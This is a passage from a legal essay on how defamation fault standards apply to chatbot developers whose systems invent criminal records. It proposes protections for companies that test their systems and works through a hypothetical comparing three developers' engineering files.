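But the willful blindness doctrine is narrow. In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's test, which had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. A developer that never thought of testing, or put it off without much suspicion of a problem, is not willfully blind. A developer that suspects a high error rate may still have no belief about whether the accusation against a particular treasurer is true. *Global-Tech* was a patent case, although the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* suggests that its standard could extend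 to all federal crimes that require knowledge. Public figures can already use the similar rule on purposeful avoidance from *Harte-Hanks*, which helps them more because they need to prove only reckless disregard.

### Protecting companies that test

A legislature could reduce companies' legal risk from testing by offering a safe harbor, which protects them from liability if they meet certain conditions. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defense to some data-breach lawsuits if their written security programs reasonably conform to a recognized framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. A similar law for chatbots, based on NIST's generative AI profile, would leave the dentist worse off, because a company could qualify for the defense by following the profile without ever measuring false accusations.

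A presumption of care seems more modest, and by itself it would change little. It would treat a developer with a complete file as careful unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, but the plaintiff already has to prove negligence. The presumption would matter more if the law also required stronger proof, such as clear and convincing evidence. That would be hard to justify when the plaintiff is a private person who has no access to the company's files before suing.

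It seems better to protect the test result, perhaps by barring plaintiffs from using it to prove what the developer knew if the developer acted on it within, say, 60 days. Similarly, under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety measure taken after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent before it. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 can also protect a company from state penalties if it discovers its own violation through testing, but the act doesn't cover defamation or let private people sue.

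One objection to this protection is that a treasurer whom the chatbot defames on day 30 would lose his best evidence. He would be worse off only if the developer would have run the test without the protection, since otherwise the evidence would never have existed. The law could reduce that harm by requiring the developer to block the worst query classes while it works on a fix, and by ending the protection once the developer receives notice of a particular falsehood.

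State legislatures could pass such a law, since *Sullivan* and *Gertz* set minimum protections for defendants and a state may offer more. But a broad immunity might not survive in a state like Texas, whose constitution guarantees a remedy for injuries to reputation.

### The levels of fault in an engineering file

The table matches each level of fault with conduct and documents. All of it is inference, and the entry on error rates above 50% depends on the class argument, which no court has accepted.

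| Fault | Conduct | Documents that would show it | Documents that would rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Releasing without testing statements about people | A hazard analysis or test plan that omits them | Dated plan and results for the relevant query class |
| Negligence | Leaving out a worthwhile precaution | An expert's costing; evidence that other developers use it | A record of why the developer rejected it, with realistic figures |
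| Negligence | Handling complaints slowly | A log with unexplained gaps | A log showing a prompt check, block and retest |
| Reckless disregard | Releasing while believing that most accusations in a class are false | A measured rate well above half, and a release decision signed by someone who read it | A retest before release; a reasoned answer that she believed |
| Reckless disregard | Avoiding a test or complaint for fear of the answer | A message giving that reason; a class missing from the results | A genuine reason written at the time, such as an equivalent earlier test |
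| Knowledge | Leaving an accusation in place after confirming that it is false | A log entry marking it false, with no block | Records of a block that the staff reasonably believed had worked |
| Knowledge | Removing a filter that stops a known falsehood | A change order from someone who knew its purpose | Records showing that a software fault disabled it |

A private figure needs only the kind of record described in one of the negligence rows to recover for actual injury. A public figure needs the kind described in one of the other four rows, as does a private figure who seeks presumed or punitive damages for a statement on a matter of public concern.

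### Three developers with the same error rate

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, build chatbots on the same model with the same search engine, and none of them has a namesake check. When users ask about the criminal records of locally known people, each chatbot invents a conviction for 2% of those who have none. Few of the people users ask about have convictions, so 69% of the accusations are false. Each chatbot has told a user that a county treasurer and a dentist went to prison. Neither man has a criminal record or had complained before. A namesake check costing $50,000 would have prevented both statements and was clearly worth the burden.

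Alder tested its chatbot on 1,000 people, half of whom had real convictions, and found that only 2% of the accusations were false. Its vice president read the result, rejected the namesake check because it would prevent so few errors, and ordered a retest in three months. The treasurer will almost certainly lose, because the vice president believed that the chatbot's accusations were nearly always true. The dentist has an arguable case. His expert will point out that the test group was nothing like the people users ask about, and that NIST suggests checking whether the two groups are alike. Alder's file gives it a real defense, because the company can argue that it tested more carefully than its competitors and made an honest statistical mistake. The dentist should still win if a competent statistician would have caught the mistake.

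Birch has no hazard analysis and never tested its system's statements about people. Nobody there suspected a problem, so the treasurer loses again. The dentist's case is strong because an ordinary test would have exposed the errors and a cheap check would have prevented the one about him. He needs to show both. If no worthwhile precaution had existed, the lack of testing would not have caused his injury, and Birch could win even without any record of analysis or testing.

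Cedar ran a realistic test and measured the 69%. Its head of product read the report and signed the release, noting that the namesake check would delay the launch by two weeks. These records are very strong evidence for the dentist. The treasurer also has a serious case if a court accepts the class argument. Both men could then seek punitive damages.

So the treasurer has a weaker case against Birch than against Cedar, although Birch's chatbot told users the same thing and Birch did less to check. This follows from *St. Amant* and is a defect in the rule as applied to software. But Cedar is in this position because its head of product did not accept the two-week delay, not because it ran the test. With the delay, Cedar would have had the most accurate of the three chatbots and the best records.

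The differences between the files matter much less once the treasurer sends all three companies a certified copy of his clean record and the people who can block the accusation have read it.
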